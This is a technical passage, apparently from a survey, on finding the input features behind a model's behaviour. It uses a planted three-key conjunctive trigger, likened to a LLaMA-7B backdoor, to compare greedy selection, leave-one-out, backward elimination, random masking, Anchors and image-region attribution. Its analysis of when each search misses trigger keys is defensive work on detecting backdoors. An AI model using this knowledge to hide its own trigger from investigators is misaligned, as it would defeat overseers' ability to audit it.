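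The theory gives little reason to expect such a good result. Bian and colleagues note that a greedy set can also be compared with the best set of a smaller size. If greedy selection makes K picks and the best set has k features, the greedy set is guaranteed at least 1 − e^(−γK/k) of the best set's score. With γ = 0.105, six picks are guaranteed only 19 per cent of the best score for three tokens, while the actual run exceeds that best score. Guaranteeing 90 per cent would take 66 picks, but the prompt has only 20 tokens.

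A larger budget stops helping once the leak is 0. At step 4, the three keys tie with the 14 inert tokens because all 17 have a gain of zero. If greedy selection breaks ties at random, the chance that it picks keys in the next two steps is 3/17 × 2/16, or about 2.2 per cent. The third key stands out only after the other two have been picked. In the other 97.8 per cent of runs, the score after six picks is still 0.24. Trained models can have leaks this low, as the LLaMA-7B backdoor described earlier shows.

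### Measures built for complementary features

The submodularity ratio compares the sizes of gains, so it is low for conjunctive triggers, whose keys gain much more together than separately. The supermodular degree d instead counts how many features affect one another. Feature v is a partner of u if, for at least one set S, adding u to S gives a larger gain when v is added first. The degree d is the largest number of partners that any feature has. It is 0 for submodular functions and 2 for a conjunction of three keys, since each key has the other two as partners.

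Feldman and Izsak (2014), in *Constrained Monotone Function Maximization and the Supermodular Degree*, use this measure in an algorithm that adds features in bundles. In each round, it tests every feature together with all its partners and adds the bundle with the largest joint gain. A round closes at least 1/k of the gap to the optimum, for much the same reason as before. But it uses up to d + 1 of the k places in the budget, so there may be only k/(d + 1) rounds. The guaranteed share is therefore 1 − e^(−1/(d+1)). (A refined version of the algorithm covers budgets that are not a multiple of the bundle size.)

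The guarantee is 0.39 for two keys, 0.28 for three and 0.18 for five. It doesn't depend on the leak, so it also holds for the pure conjunction, where γ = 0. In the 20-token prompt, the algorithm does much better than its guarantee. The bundle for any key is the whole trigger, which scores 1.00, while the best other bundle is a single decoy, which scores 0.08. The algorithm therefore finds all three keys in one round of 20 trials.

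However, the algorithm needs a list of every feature's partners. Feldman and Izsak assume an oracle that supplies it on request. Attribution has no such oracle, and a key's partners are the rest of the trigger, which is what the investigator is trying to find. Partners are also hard to find by testing pairs. In the 20-token prompt, a key gains 0.05 whether the input is empty or already contains one other key. The interaction between two keys appears only when the third is also present.

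Chen, Teng and Zhang (2018), in *Capturing Complementarity in Set Functions by Going Beyond Submodularity/Subadditivity*, remove the need for the list. They first point out that the supermodular degree can exaggerate how complicated a function is. Suppose a behaviour appears when any two of m keys are present, as in the two-of-three rule discussed earlier. Every key is a partner of every other, so the degree is m − 1, even though each key needs only one partner.

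Their alternative measure, the supermodular width, is the size of the largest set W such that, for some feature v and some set S, adding v gains more after all of W joins S than after any proper subset of W does. The any-two-of-m rule has width 1, because a second partner adds nothing once the first is in. The all-keys rule with three keys has width 2, because the third key needs both of the others. The width is never more than the degree.

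In each round, their algorithm tries every group of up to w + 1 features, where w is the width, and adds the best group. Its guaranteed share is 1 − e^(−1/(w+1)). For the two-of-three rule, that is 0.39, compared with 0.28 for the guarantee based on the degree. The algorithm needs no list of partners, but it must be given the width, and the number of trials grows steeply with the width. For a width of 2, the first round takes 1,350 trials on a prompt of 20 tokens and about 167 million on a prompt of 1,000. For a five-key trigger, the first round on the longer prompt would take more than 8 trillion. With a three-key trigger and a budget of three, the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search.

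Bai and Bilmes take a different approach. They suppose that f is the sum of a submodular part and a supermodular part g, both monotone, and apply ordinary forward greedy selection. Writing N for the set of all features, they define the supermodular curvature as

κ = 1 − min over i of g({i}) / [g(N) − g(N \ {i})]

The numerator is what a feature adds to an empty input, and the denominator is its leave-one-out score. κ is 0 if no feature's gain depends on which others are present, and 1 if some feature adds nothing alone but something when all the others are present. When the submodular part adds a fixed amount for each feature, greedy selection reaches at least a fraction 1 − κ of the optimal value. The guarantee is lower if that part has diminishing returns.

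Unlike γ, κ is easy to compute, because it needs at most 2n + 1 evaluations of g, or 41 for 20 tokens. But its guarantee for the 20-token prompt is even weaker. A key adds 0.05 alone and has a leave-one-out score of 0.90, so κ = 0.94 and the guaranteed share is 0.06. Even this requires splitting the score well into its two parts. If the leaks are put in the submodular part, a single key adds nothing to g, so κ = 1 and the guaranteed share is 0. Someone studying a network can measure only the total score, so they would have to find a suitable split themselves. Bai and Bilmes also prove that some monotone functions cannot be split this way.

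Curvature gives a better guarantee than degree when there are many weak interactions. Suppose the score of a set of s tokens is s^1.05, so that each token adds slightly more than the one before. In a prompt of 20 tokens, each token interacts with all the others, so the degree is 19. The guarantee based on degree is 0.05, while the curvature κ is 0.18, which gives a guarantee of 0.82. Conjunctive triggers are the opposite case, because each token interacts with few others but very strongly.

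The table compares the guarantees for a budget of three. In the 20-token prompt, forward greedy selection actually reaches 0.24.

| Measure | Algorithm | Guaranteed share, 20-token prompt | Guaranteed share, pure conjunction of three keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submodularity ratio | forward greedy | 0.14 | 0 |
| Submodularity ratio and curvature α | forward greedy | 0.15 | 0 |
| Supermodular curvature κ | forward greedy | 0.06 | 0 |
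| Supermodular degree | bundles, with a list of partners | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Supermodular width | all groups of up to three | 0.28 | 0.28 |

### When no efficient algorithm does better

Several of these limits apply to every efficient algorithm, not just greedy ones, where "efficient" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. Sakaue (2019), in *On Maximization of Weakly Modular Functions*, reviews the main results. For submodular functions, Nemhauser and Wolsey proved in 1978 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e if it can only evaluate f on sets of its choice. Harshaw and colleagues proved in 2019 that the corresponding limit for functions with submodularity ratio γ is 1 − e^(−γ). Sakaue showed that this limit holds even when the features are not too redundant.

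Feldman and Izsak show that, for monotone functions in general, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the optimum, however small, if the small-set expansion hypothesis is true. This unproved conjecture concerns how hard it is to tell whether a network of points and links contains a small, nearly isolated cluster. The functions in the proof consist entirely of two-key conjunctions. Each feature is a point, and a set's score is the number of links with both ends in the set. A single two-key trigger is easy to find by testing all the pairs, but the problem becomes hard when many pairs overlap and the budget allows only some of the points to be selected.

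Another of their examples does not depend on a conjecture. Suppose there are n features and the budget is n/2. Every set of more than n/2 features scores 1, and every other set scores 0, except for one secret set of exactly n/2 features, which also scores 1. Testing any other set reveals almost nothing about which set is the secret one. With 20 features there are 184,756 candidates, and with 100 there are about 10^29. A list of partners would not help, since every feature is a partner of every other.

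Limits also apply to functions of known complexity. Chen and colleagues proved that for functions of width w, an algorithm that guarantees any fixed amount more than 1/(w + 1) needs a number of evaluations that grows almost exponentially with the budget. For width 2 this limit is 0.33, not far above the 0.28 that their algorithm guarantees. Bai and Bilmes proved that for functions with supermodular curvature κ, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − κ unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

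These results all describe worst cases, and a single conjunctive trigger can be easier. In the secret-set example, removing one feature from the full input never changes the score, so the first removals give no information about which features are in the set. In a pure conjunction, removing a key drops the score from 1 to 0, while removing an inert token leaves it at 1. Testing 20 single removals on a triggered input of 20 tokens therefore finds every key, even though γ is 0 and forward greedy selection almost always fails.

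## Adding features, removing them and masking at random

Single removals find keys that forward greedy selection misses because they test each key with the rest of the prompt present, whereas forward selection starts from an empty input. In the 20-token prompt, a key adds 0.05 to an empty input, less than a decoy's 0.08, but its leave-one-out score is 0.90, eleven times a decoy's.

### The dual of a value function

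Removal has a value function of its own, the dual of f. Writing N for the full input, it is

f*(S) = f(N) − f(N without S)

This is how much the score drops when we remove all of S from the full input, so the leave-one-out score of feature i is f*({i}).

The dual turns AND into OR. In a pure conjunction, f(N) = 1, and the behaviour needs every key, so removing S reduces the score to 0 if S contains at least one key and leaves it at 1 otherwise. The drop in score, f*(S), is therefore 1 when S contains at least one key and 0 when it contains none.

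The dual also turns increasing returns into diminishing ones. For a feature i outside S,

f*(S ∪ {i}) − f*(S) = f(N without S) − f(N without S ∪ {i})

The right-hand side is what i adds, under f, to the set of all other features outside S. That set shrinks as S grows. If f is supermodular, i never adds more to a smaller set than to a larger one that contains it, so its gain under f* can't rise as S grows, which makes f* submodular. Reversing the inequality shows that a submodular f has a supermodular dual. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, lists both facts among the basic properties of dual games.

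The 20-token score is a sum of conjunctions with positive weights, so it is supermodular and its dual is submodular.

| Tokens removed from the full prompt | Drop in f |
|---|---|
| one inert token | 0.00 |
| one decoy | 0.08 |
| one key | 0.90 |
| two keys | 0.95 |
| one key and one decoy | 0.98 |
| three keys | 1.00 |
| one key and two decoys | 1.06 |

The classical guarantee of 63 per cent therefore applies to greedy removal, which repeatedly removes the token that lowers the score most. With a budget of three tokens, greedy removal exceeds this guarantee and achieves the largest possible drop, 1.06. It first removes a key, which lowers the score by 0.90. Removing another key would then lower the score by only 0.05, so it removes two decoys instead. Greedy removal is good at disarming a trigger because removing one key is enough, but it is poor at identifying the trigger because it can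 leave the other keys unfound, as it does here.

Plain leave-one-out identifies the keys better because it never updates, so all three score 0.90. The updating that stops greedy selection from picking the same fact twice also makes greedy removal ignore the second and third keys.

The removal scores also show that the keys act jointly. If every token acted separately, the 20 leave-one-out scores would add up to the full score of 1.24, but they add up to 2.94. Removing pairs shows which tokens act jointly. Removing two keys together lowers the score by 0.95, far less than the 1.80 sum of their separate scores, while removing a key and a decoy lowers it by exactly the sum of theirs. Adding pairs to an empty input reveals none of this. Some methods for images combine the adding and removing scores, and the same duality between adding and removing holds when researchers switch off a network's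 internal components.

### Backward elimination and sufficient input subsets

Backward elimination isolates a pure conjunction in n tests, one per feature. It masks each feature in turn, in any order, leaving it masked if the behaviour persists and restoring it if the behaviour stops. This removes every inert feature and keeps all the keys, however many there are. The procedure also works on the 20-token prompt if the threshold for counting the behaviour as present is above 0.34, the score with one key missing, and no higher than 1.00, the score of the bare trigger. With a threshold of 1.10, it would also keep two decoys.

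Carter and colleagues mask the least important feature at each step until none are left. They then restore features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the score passes the threshold, and call the restored features a sufficient input subset. In the 20-token prompt, the method masks the inert tokens first, then the decoys, then the keys. With a threshold of 0.90, restoring the last three tokens masked raises the score from 0 to 0.05, then 0.10, then 1.00, so the subset is exactly the trigger.

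Carter and colleagues continue masking to the end because the score can fall below the threshold and then recover. This happened with an image of a handwritten 9, where stopping at the first fall would have returned an unnecessarily large set of pixels. The same can happen with text. Suppose the word "amber" triggers a behaviour unless the prompt contains an unmatched bracket, and the prompt contains "amber" and one matched pair. Masking either bracket stops the behaviour, so a procedure that stops there keeps "amber" and both brackets. Masking both brackets restores the behaviour, so "amber" alone is enough. Carter and colleagues guarantee only that removing any single feature from their final set makes the score fall below the threshold.

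In experiments, the method selected features that worked well together. One test used a network that rates the aroma described in beer reviews. When other methods, including leave-one-out, chose the same number of words, the network's score on those words alone often fell far short of the threshold. Another test used 422 networks that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. Biologists know the short patterns that these proteins recognise, and the sufficient subsets matched those patterns more closely than the other methods' selections did. A binding pattern resembles a conjunction because several DNA letters have to be in place together. The result is therefore some evidence that backward selection handles conjunctions that nobody planted.

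### When removing a key changes nothing

Removal fails when the prompt contains more keys than the trigger needs. If each of the three keys occurs twice, removing one copy leaves the other in place, so every key has a leave-one-out score of zero. The scores are also zero when the prompt contains two separate triggers and either is enough, because removing a key from one leaves the other intact.

Duplicating the keys creates new conjunctions in the dual. Stopping the behaviour now requires removing both copies of at least one key, so each pair of copies is a conjunctive trigger for the *absence* of the behaviour. Greedy removal misses these pairs for the same reason forward greedy selection misses the original keys.

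Backward elimination copes better because it doesn't put the first copy back before testing the second. It still returns only one trigger, and the order of removal determines which. If two triggers share no keys, it removes the first key it tests, because the other trigger still produces the behaviour. It then has to keep every key of that other trigger. If the trigger it found is deleted from the original prompt, the behaviour will continue.

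Carter and colleagues respond by repeating the search. They mask the first sufficient subset, look for another among the remaining features, and stop when those features no longer reach the threshold. One beer review contained three such subsets for its positive aroma rating. Masking all the subsets found brings the score below the threshold, so if adding features never lowers the score, the subsets include at least one key from every trigger in the input. The search can still miss triggers that overlap. Under the two-of-three rule, it reports only one pair, because the third key does nothing alone.

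Ordinary documents often state the same fact in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long reports with charts and tables, for which benchmark designers had labelled where the answer appears. In 19.5 per cent of the questions in one test sample, another place in the document stated a required fact just as precisely. They then masked the labelled place and asked each of four models the questions it had previously answered correctly. The table gives the percentage that each model still answered correctly.

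| Model | No other copy, labelled place masked | Copies exist, labelled place masked | Copies exist, all known copies masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.7 | 86.2 | 31.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 20.4 | 76.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3 | 93.8 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 11.4 | 76.0 | 20.0 |

Each model had only 25 to 32 questions with copies, but for roughly half of them, removing one copy would wrongly suggest that the answer didn't depend on the copied fact. Masking the copies found by a program closed 78 per cent of the gap between masking one place and masking them all. The equivalent for a trigger is to mask every occurrence of a word together. That deals with repeated keys, but not with two triggers made of different words, because the investigator doesn't know which words can stand in for which.

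Yuan and colleagues point out that if two regions state the same fact, no combination of maskings, including masking both, shows which one the model read.

A backup source can also lie outside the input, in what the model learned in training, where masking cannot remove it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested attribution methods on claims that a model could have taken from either retrieved passages or its training. The leave-one-out score separated the two sources with an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667 across six models (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). If the model remembers a fact, removing the passage that states it may have little effect on the output, whether or not the model used that passage.

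Some methods are designed to give duplicates low scores. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes RISE, which scores each piece of context by what it adds to the rest and shifts credit away from repeated material. This suits someone who wants a short list of sources, but it would hide keys that occur twice from an investigator looking for a trigger. The same paper notes that removal can also give scores that are too high. Deleting the user's question disrupts almost any answer, so the question can receive most of the credit even when the evidence is elsewhere.

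### Why the smallest sufficient set is hard to find

Suppose a prompt contains a two-key trigger and a separate five-key trigger. If backward elimination breaks the two-key trigger first, it returns the five keys, and removing any one of them stops the behaviour. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) calls such a set subset-minimal and the smallest sufficient set overall cardinally minimal.

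The strictest definition of a sufficient set requires the prediction to stay the same whatever values the other features take. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the smallest such set is NP-hard even for decision trees. For neural networks the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder still. Part of the difficulty is that checking even one candidate set means confirming that no setting of the remaining features changes the prediction.

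*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) defines a version of the problem in which the features outside the set take the values of one chosen baseline. Checking a candidate set then takes one run, but there are still 2ⁿ candidates. Bassan and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within any bounded multiple of the smallest size when explaining a neural network's prediction on one input. This holds even if the replacement values come from a single data point, which is close to masking with a fixed baseline. Like the limits on greedy selection, this is a worst-case result.

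Explaining a model's average behaviour over many inputs is easier. Bassan and colleagues consider the average chance that a prediction survives keeping a feature set S fixed and redrawing the other features from the data, and the average chance that it changes after redrawing S and keeping the rest. The second average is the dual of the first, since keeping every feature always preserves the prediction. If the features are independent, the first average is supermodular and the second submodular, for any model. Both are also monotone, so backward elimination always ends with a subset-minimal set.

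For a single input, these scores need not be monotone, supermodular or submodular. The easier problem, which averages over inputs, is little help in finding a rare trigger, because a behaviour that occurs in one input out of 10,000 barely changes the average.

### Testing features in random contexts

Testing one feature at a time misses conjunctions when all other features are masked, and misses features that are redundant with each other when all others are kept. A compromise is to test each feature in many random contexts, keeping every other feature with probability p and masking it otherwise. Setting p = 0 gives the first step of forward greedy selection, and p = 1 gives the leave-one-out score.

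In a pure conjunction of k keys, a key has a gain of 1 only if the random context includes the k − 1 others, so its expected gain is p^(k−1). If every key occurs twice, a copy matters only when the other copy is masked and each other key has at least one copy left, so the expected gain is (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)²)^(k−1). With two separate triggers of k keys each, the other trigger must also be incomplete, which gives p^(k−1)(1 − p^k).

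| Keys in the prompt | p = 0 | p = 1/2 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three keys | 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1 |
| ten keys | 0 | 0.002 | 0.39 | 1 |
| three keys, each occurring twice | 0 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0 |
| two triggers of three keys each | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |

Random contexts give the keys a positive score in all four cases, but at p = 1/2 the score, apart from the leak, halves with each additional key. In the 20-token prompt, a key scores 0.05 + 0.85 × 1/4, or 0.26, well above a decoy's 0.08. With five keys, each would still score 0.10, but with six, each would score 0.077, just below the decoys. With ten, each would score 0.052, almost all of it from the leak.

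Sampling makes long triggers even harder to find. At p = 1/2, all ten keys appear together in about one in 1,024 runs, so 5,000 runs would show the behaviour about five times. Raising p to 0.9 completes the trigger in about 35 per cent of runs, but weakens the scores of duplicated keys. An investigator who doesn't know the number of keys or copies has reason to try several values of p.

Hsieh and colleagues' Greedy-AS combines random contexts with greedy selection. At each step, it keeps the features already picked, adds random subsets of the others and estimates each unpicked feature's average gain by linear regression on 5,000 sampled subsets. With p = 1/2 and nothing yet picked, this average is the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power in game theory. In the 20-token prompt, with accurate estimates, the method picks the three keys in its first three steps, with average gains of 0.26,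 0.48 and 0.90. Each key picked raises the average gain of those remaining, whereas in greedy removal, removing the first key hid the effect of the others.

Hsieh and colleagues compared Greedy-AS with ordinary forward greedy selection and with a single round of random contexts. They scored each selection by the size of the smallest pixel change that makes a classifier change its answer, rather than by masking. A lower score is better when only the selected pixels may change, and a higher score is better when only the other pixels may change. The table shows average results for 100 images each of handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (ImageNet).

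| Method | Digits, selected pixels change (lower is better) | Digits, other pixels change (higher is better) | Photographs, selected pixels change (lower is better) | Photographs, other pixels change (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 98.01 | 43.97 | 31.62 |
| One round of random contexts | 83.59 | 86.37 | 47.07 | 24.54 |
| Forward greedy | 171.56 | 83.57 | 58.45 | 21.16 |
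| Random order | 193.75 | 64.44 | 56.11 | 17.98 |

When only the selected pixels could change, forward greedy selection was little better than a random order on digits and slightly worse on photographs. Hsieh and colleagues attribute this to its ignoring how features work together. A likely reason is that changing a few pixels seldom changes the model's answer, so the first steps have little to compare. On this measure, one round of random contexts brought most of the improvement. Repeating it helped more when only the other pixels could change. These images contain no known trigger, so the results support random contexts in general but don't show how often they recover keys.

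Random masking doesn't help when the model's memory holds a spare copy of the information. *Cited but Unused* also tested ContextCite, which fits a simple approximation to 64 random maskings per claim. On Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.507, no better than chance and slightly below leave-one-out's 0.541.

### Searching for a rule

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) searches directly for conjunctions, whereas the methods so far score features or reduce a set of them. An anchor is a rule, such as "the review contains 'not' and 'bad'", that keeps the model's prediction the same in at least 95 per cent of cases when the rest of the input varies. This percentage is the rule's precision. For text, the method varies the other words by substituting similar words of the same grammatical type.

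An earlier version, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), built the rule greedily, adding whichever condition raised precision most. This can find a conjunction if words outside the rule sometimes stay unchanged. Suppose each does so half the time. In a pure conjunction of three keys, a rule with only an inert word has a precision of 1/8, and a rule with only one key has 1/4. Adding the second key raises precision to 1/2, and adding the third raises it to 1. With more keys, the first step becomes difficult again. To save runs, Ribeiro and colleagues accept any candidate whose precision is within 0.1 of the best. With four keys, the best first word has a precision of 1/8 and an inert word has 1/16, so the search may choose the inert word.

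Since a greedy search can't undo a bad choice, *Anchors* uses beam search, which keeps the ten best rules at each step and extends all of them. The benefit is largest when the first step gives no information. Suppose every word outside the rule always changes, so all incomplete rules have a precision of zero and the search has to keep ten at random. For a two-key trigger among 20 tokens, greedy search succeeds 10 per cent of the time and beam search 76 per cent. For three keys, the figures are 1.6 and about 15 per cent. A wider beam therefore helps with short triggers, but to find longer ones reliably, the search still needs individual keys to raise the precision.

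If several rules are precise enough, the search returns the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of the varied inputs that the rule applies to. A second trigger can therefore go unreported, as with backward elimination. Unlike masking, substitution can reveal a blocker, because a replacement word might be one and stop the behaviour even though both keys are present. With a large vocabulary, this would rarely happen by chance.

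Anchors become long when a prediction is close to the model's decision boundary. For one person, a model gave a 57 per cent probability of a salary above $50,000, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including age, race and occupation. Such a rule is accurate, but readers learn little from it except that almost any change would alter the prediction.

Stating the result as a rule seems to help people apply it correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's answers to questions about two images, or to say they didn't know. After seeing one anchor, the students were right in 93.0 per cent of their predictions for one image and 98.9 per cent for the other. After seeing one explanation that gave each word a separate weight, they were right in 57.5 and 76.3 per cent. Students who saw an anchor also made about half as many predictions, which suggests they could tell when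 the rule didn't apply.

However, an anchor can include several conditions even when they have no joint effect on the underlying score. In the additive model described earlier, where each key adds one third, a behaviour that appears once the score reaches 0.9 needs all three keys, so the search returns the same rule as for a conjunctive trigger. A sufficient input subset has the same limitation, because it also depends on a threshold.

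## Greedy attribution of image regions and why it usually works

Forward greedy selection fails on the 20-token prompt, yet it produces some of the best-scoring explanations of image models. The usual procedure divides an image into roughly 25 to 100 regions and applies greedy selection to them. Three papers led by the computer scientist Ruoyu Chen justify this by claiming that the score has diminishing returns, so that the classical guarantee applies and greedy selection reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible score. A 2026 proof shows that the core of their score cannot have diminishing returns except in a trivial case. Part of the explanation for the good results is instead that the score combines the effect of adding regions with the effect of removing them.

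### A score that looks in both directions

*Less Is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats image attribution as choosing a few regions that maximise a submodular function with four terms. The consistency score measures how well the revealed regions match a target, such as the network's internal representation of the whole image. The collaboration score measures how badly the rest of the image matches that target. The other two terms reward confident predictions and regions that differ from one another. Chen and colleagues included the collaboration score because some regions have little effect alone but are indispensable in a group.

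The first two terms make up the two-sided score

F(S) = f(S) + f(N) − f(N without S)

where N is again the full input. F(S) is high if the regions in S are enough to produce the behaviour and if the behaviour weakens without them. In the terms of the previous section, F is the value function plus its dual.

*Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects they find. Its f(S) is high if the detector, shown only the regions in S, draws a box that overlaps the target box and confidently gives it the right label. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the four-term score again in a method named LiMA, with weights of 20 for consistency, 5 for collaboration and at most 0.05 for each of the other two terms.

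The LiMA experiments test each half of the score separately and then both together. They use the insertion score, the average value of f as the regions appear in the chosen order, which is higher when f rises early. For ImageBind, a model that handles images, text and sound, greedy selection scored 0.632 with the adding half alone, 0.560 with the removing half alone and 0.740 with both. On images that ImageBind had misclassified, with f measuring its response to the correct class, the scores were 0.295, 0.269 and 0.468.

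These results are evidence that image regions interact. If each region added a fixed amount, f and its dual would be the same function, and combining them would not change the order.

### The conditions for diminishing returns

The 2024 proof of submodularity assumes that every region is small and that every added region contributes to the explanation. Chen and colleagues use the network's gradient to approximate the effect of a small region. They conclude that the region adds almost the same amount to a small set as to a larger one, because both amounts are close to zero. This argument covers three of the four terms. The fourth, which rewards variety, is the only one with clearly diminishing returns in the proof, because a new region is more likely to resemble something in a larger set.

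The approximation is weakest for a region that completes a conjunction, because such a region can be small in area and still have a large effect. The gains over a whole run also add up to the full score, so they can't all be negligible. The other condition also fails in practice. For one correctly classified image in the paper, the network's confidence was 0.73 on the whole image and 0.95 on the selected regions alone, so adding some of the remaining regions must have lowered it.

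For object detectors, Chen and colleagues add the condition that the detector must return candidate boxes for any combination of regions. They say that most detectors do, but that those built on multimodal language models may not. Their proof also assumes that adding a region changes the detector's confidence less when more of the image is already visible. This is close to assuming diminishing returns, which a conjunction violates.

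LiMA keeps the condition that every region contributes, and adds a faster search that builds the order from both ends. At each step, it adds the region with the largest gain to the front. It then considers a few regions with the smallest gains for the back, and chooses the one with the lowest score in combination with the regions already there. Comparing these scores can keep a key from being placed at the back. Suppose greedy selection has picked one key of a pure three-key conjunction. The other two keys now have zero gain, like the inert tokens, but each still has a high two-sided score by itself because removing it stops the behaviour. If the candidates include an inert token, LiMA puts that token at the back instead.

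In tests on ImageBind, ordinary greedy selection had an insertion score of 0.810. The version with eight candidates scored 0.746 and took 62.5 per cent as long. With only one candidate, which leaves nothing to compare, the score was 0.645.

### Why the two-sided score cannot be submodular

Gu and colleagues proved that F can be submodular only if it is additive, meaning that each region adds a fixed amount regardless of which other regions are present. The proof uses an equivalent definition of submodularity: F(A) + F(B) ≥ F(A ∪ B) + F(A ∩ B) for all sets A and B.

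1. Write out F(S) and F(N without S) and add them. The terms f(S) and f(N without S) cancel, which leaves F(S) + F(N without S) = 2f(N). A set and its complement therefore always have the same total.
2. Suppose that F is submodular, and apply the inequality to the complements of A and B. The union of the complements is everything outside A ∩ B, and their intersection is everything outside A ∪ B. So F(N without A) + F(N without B) ≥ F(N without A ∩ B) + F(N without A ∪ B).
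3. By step 1, each term F(N without X) equals 2f(N) − F(X). After this substitution the constants cancel and the minus signs reverse the inequality, giving F(A) + F(B) ≤ F(A ∪ B) + F(A ∩ B).
4. This is the definition of a supermodular function. F is therefore both submodular and supermodular, which makes it additive.

Duality gives a shorter argument. Taking the dual swaps the two halves of F, so F is its own dual. The dual of a submodular function is supermodular and vice versa, so if F is either one, it must be both and therefore additive.

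The classical guarantee applies to a greedy search on F only when F is additive, and in that case one can score each region once and sort the results instead of searching.

The proof requires equal weights on the two halves, but LiMA gives the adding half four times the weight of the removing half. A sum with those weights can be submodular without being additive only if f itself is submodular, which excludes any network that responds to a conjunction.

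### The two-sided score on the 20-token prompt

Greedy selection on F does better on the 20-token prompt than greedy selection on f, but it still doesn't find the whole trigger with a budget of three. The table splits each gain into the part from adding the token to the selected set and the part from removing it from the unselected tokens.

| Step | Token added | Part from adding | Part from removing | Gain in F |
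|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | key | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | one decoy each | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 5 | key | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 6 | key | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

After the first key, adding or removing a second key doesn't change f much, so all three decoys come before the second key. A key's gain falls from 0.95 to 0.10 and then rises back to 0.95, so F has neither diminishing nor increasing returns, as the theorem requires.

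With a budget of three, the procedure returns one key and two decoys, for which F is 1.27. It misses the full trigger, even though the three keys together have the highest F of any three tokens, 2.00. One key is still enough to disarm the trigger, whereas ordinary forward selection found no keys. Ranking the tokens once by their first-round scores would find the whole trigger, as with leave-one-out scores, because each key scores 0.95 and a decoy scores 0.16.

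A two-key trigger is much easier for greedy selection to find. With the same weights, the first key has a gain of 0.95 because removing it stops the behaviour, and the second has a gain of 0.95 because adding it completes the trigger. Greedy selection therefore takes both before any decoy. In general, the first and last keys of a trigger have large gains under F and any keys in between have small ones, so a two-key trigger has no small-gain keys.

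F is exactly additive for the two-key trigger because the dual turns AND into OR, so this trigger falls under the theorem's trivial case. In a pure two-key conjunction, one key gives 0 for AND and 1 for OR, and both keys give 1 for each, so F counts the keys.

However, F no longer shows how the two tokens combine. It is 1 for one token and 2 for both, whether the behaviour needs both tokens, either token is enough, or each contributes half of the score. To tell these cases apart, one has to look at the adding and removing parts of F separately.

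For the same reason, if a prompt states a fact twice, the second copy adds as much to F as the first. This is a problem for the explanation of why greedy works that Gu and colleagues offer in place of submodularity. They assume that regions fall into groups that carry the same evidence, that the first region from a group brings most of the gain, and that the groups have diminishing returns. From these assumptions they derive a guarantee close to the classical one. But F is its own dual, so a region adds as much to the full set of other regions as it does to an empty set. It can't have a large gain when it is the first from its group and a small one when it is the last. The grouping assumption therefore can't hold for F if any group has more than one region, though it could hold for f.

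### What a greedy response curve reveals

Nobody can check every pair of sets in a 50-region image for diminishing returns, but a single greedy run can sometimes show that a function doesn't have them. If the function is submodular, the region picked at one step would have added at least as much to the score one step earlier. Greedy selection picked a different region at that earlier step, so that region's gain must have been at least as large. Gains therefore never increase during the run if the function is submodular. If any gain is larger than the one before it, the function is not submodular.

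Gu and colleagues plotted such curves for one image and two models that locate objects, Grounding DINO and Florence-2. Grounding DINO's curve flattened as more regions appeared, with a few local exceptions. Florence-2's curve steepened, with the later regions adding most, which suggests that the model needed many regions together.

The test is strict only if the curve plots the same function that the search maximised. When greedy selection on F orders the 20 tokens, f gains 0.05 at the first step and 0.08 at the second, even though keys and decoys don't interact. Small rises in f along an order chosen by F are therefore weak evidence of interaction. A curve that steepens throughout is stronger evidence, but this one comes from a single image.

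The number of model runs over a whole data set shows the same pattern. PhaseWin, the method that Gu and colleagues propose, reduces this number by relying on early gains. It scores every region once, takes the best, discards regions with very small gains and rescores only a shortlist of the others. On a standard detection benchmark with 50 regions per image, it cut the average number of runs from 2,549 to 537 for Grounding DINO, but only from 2,548 to 2,184 for Florence-2. Gu and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction to Florence-2 being further from diminishing returns.

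Chen and colleagues motivate LiMA with a "diminishing marginal effect" between inputs and outputs, but they also counted how often a single region changed the model's response by more than 0.5. Such jumps were more common in models trained on large collections of web images than in one trained on the smaller ImageNet collection, and more common still in ImageBind. Sudden drops were also more frequent in images that ImageBind misclassified. A large jump at the first step is compatible with diminishing returns, but a drop means that adding a region lowered the response, which violates the guarantee's assumptions.

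### How well greedy selection does on images

Greedy selection still scores far higher than other methods. Gu and colleagues compared it with methods that use gradients or random masks on three image classifiers, two of them versions of CLIP, which matches images with text. They divided each image into 50 regions. For misclassified images, they explained both the predicted class and the true class. The table gives the insertion score of greedy selection on F, and then that of the best method that doesn't search.

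| Classifier | Correct prediction | Wrongly chosen class | Missed true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.824 and 0.676 | 0.684 and 0.413 | 0.483 and 0.199 |
| CLIP RN101 | 0.653 and 0.463 | 0.483 and 0.254 | 0.275 and 0.098 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.793 and 0.613 | 0.667 and 0.373 | 0.436 and 0.146 |

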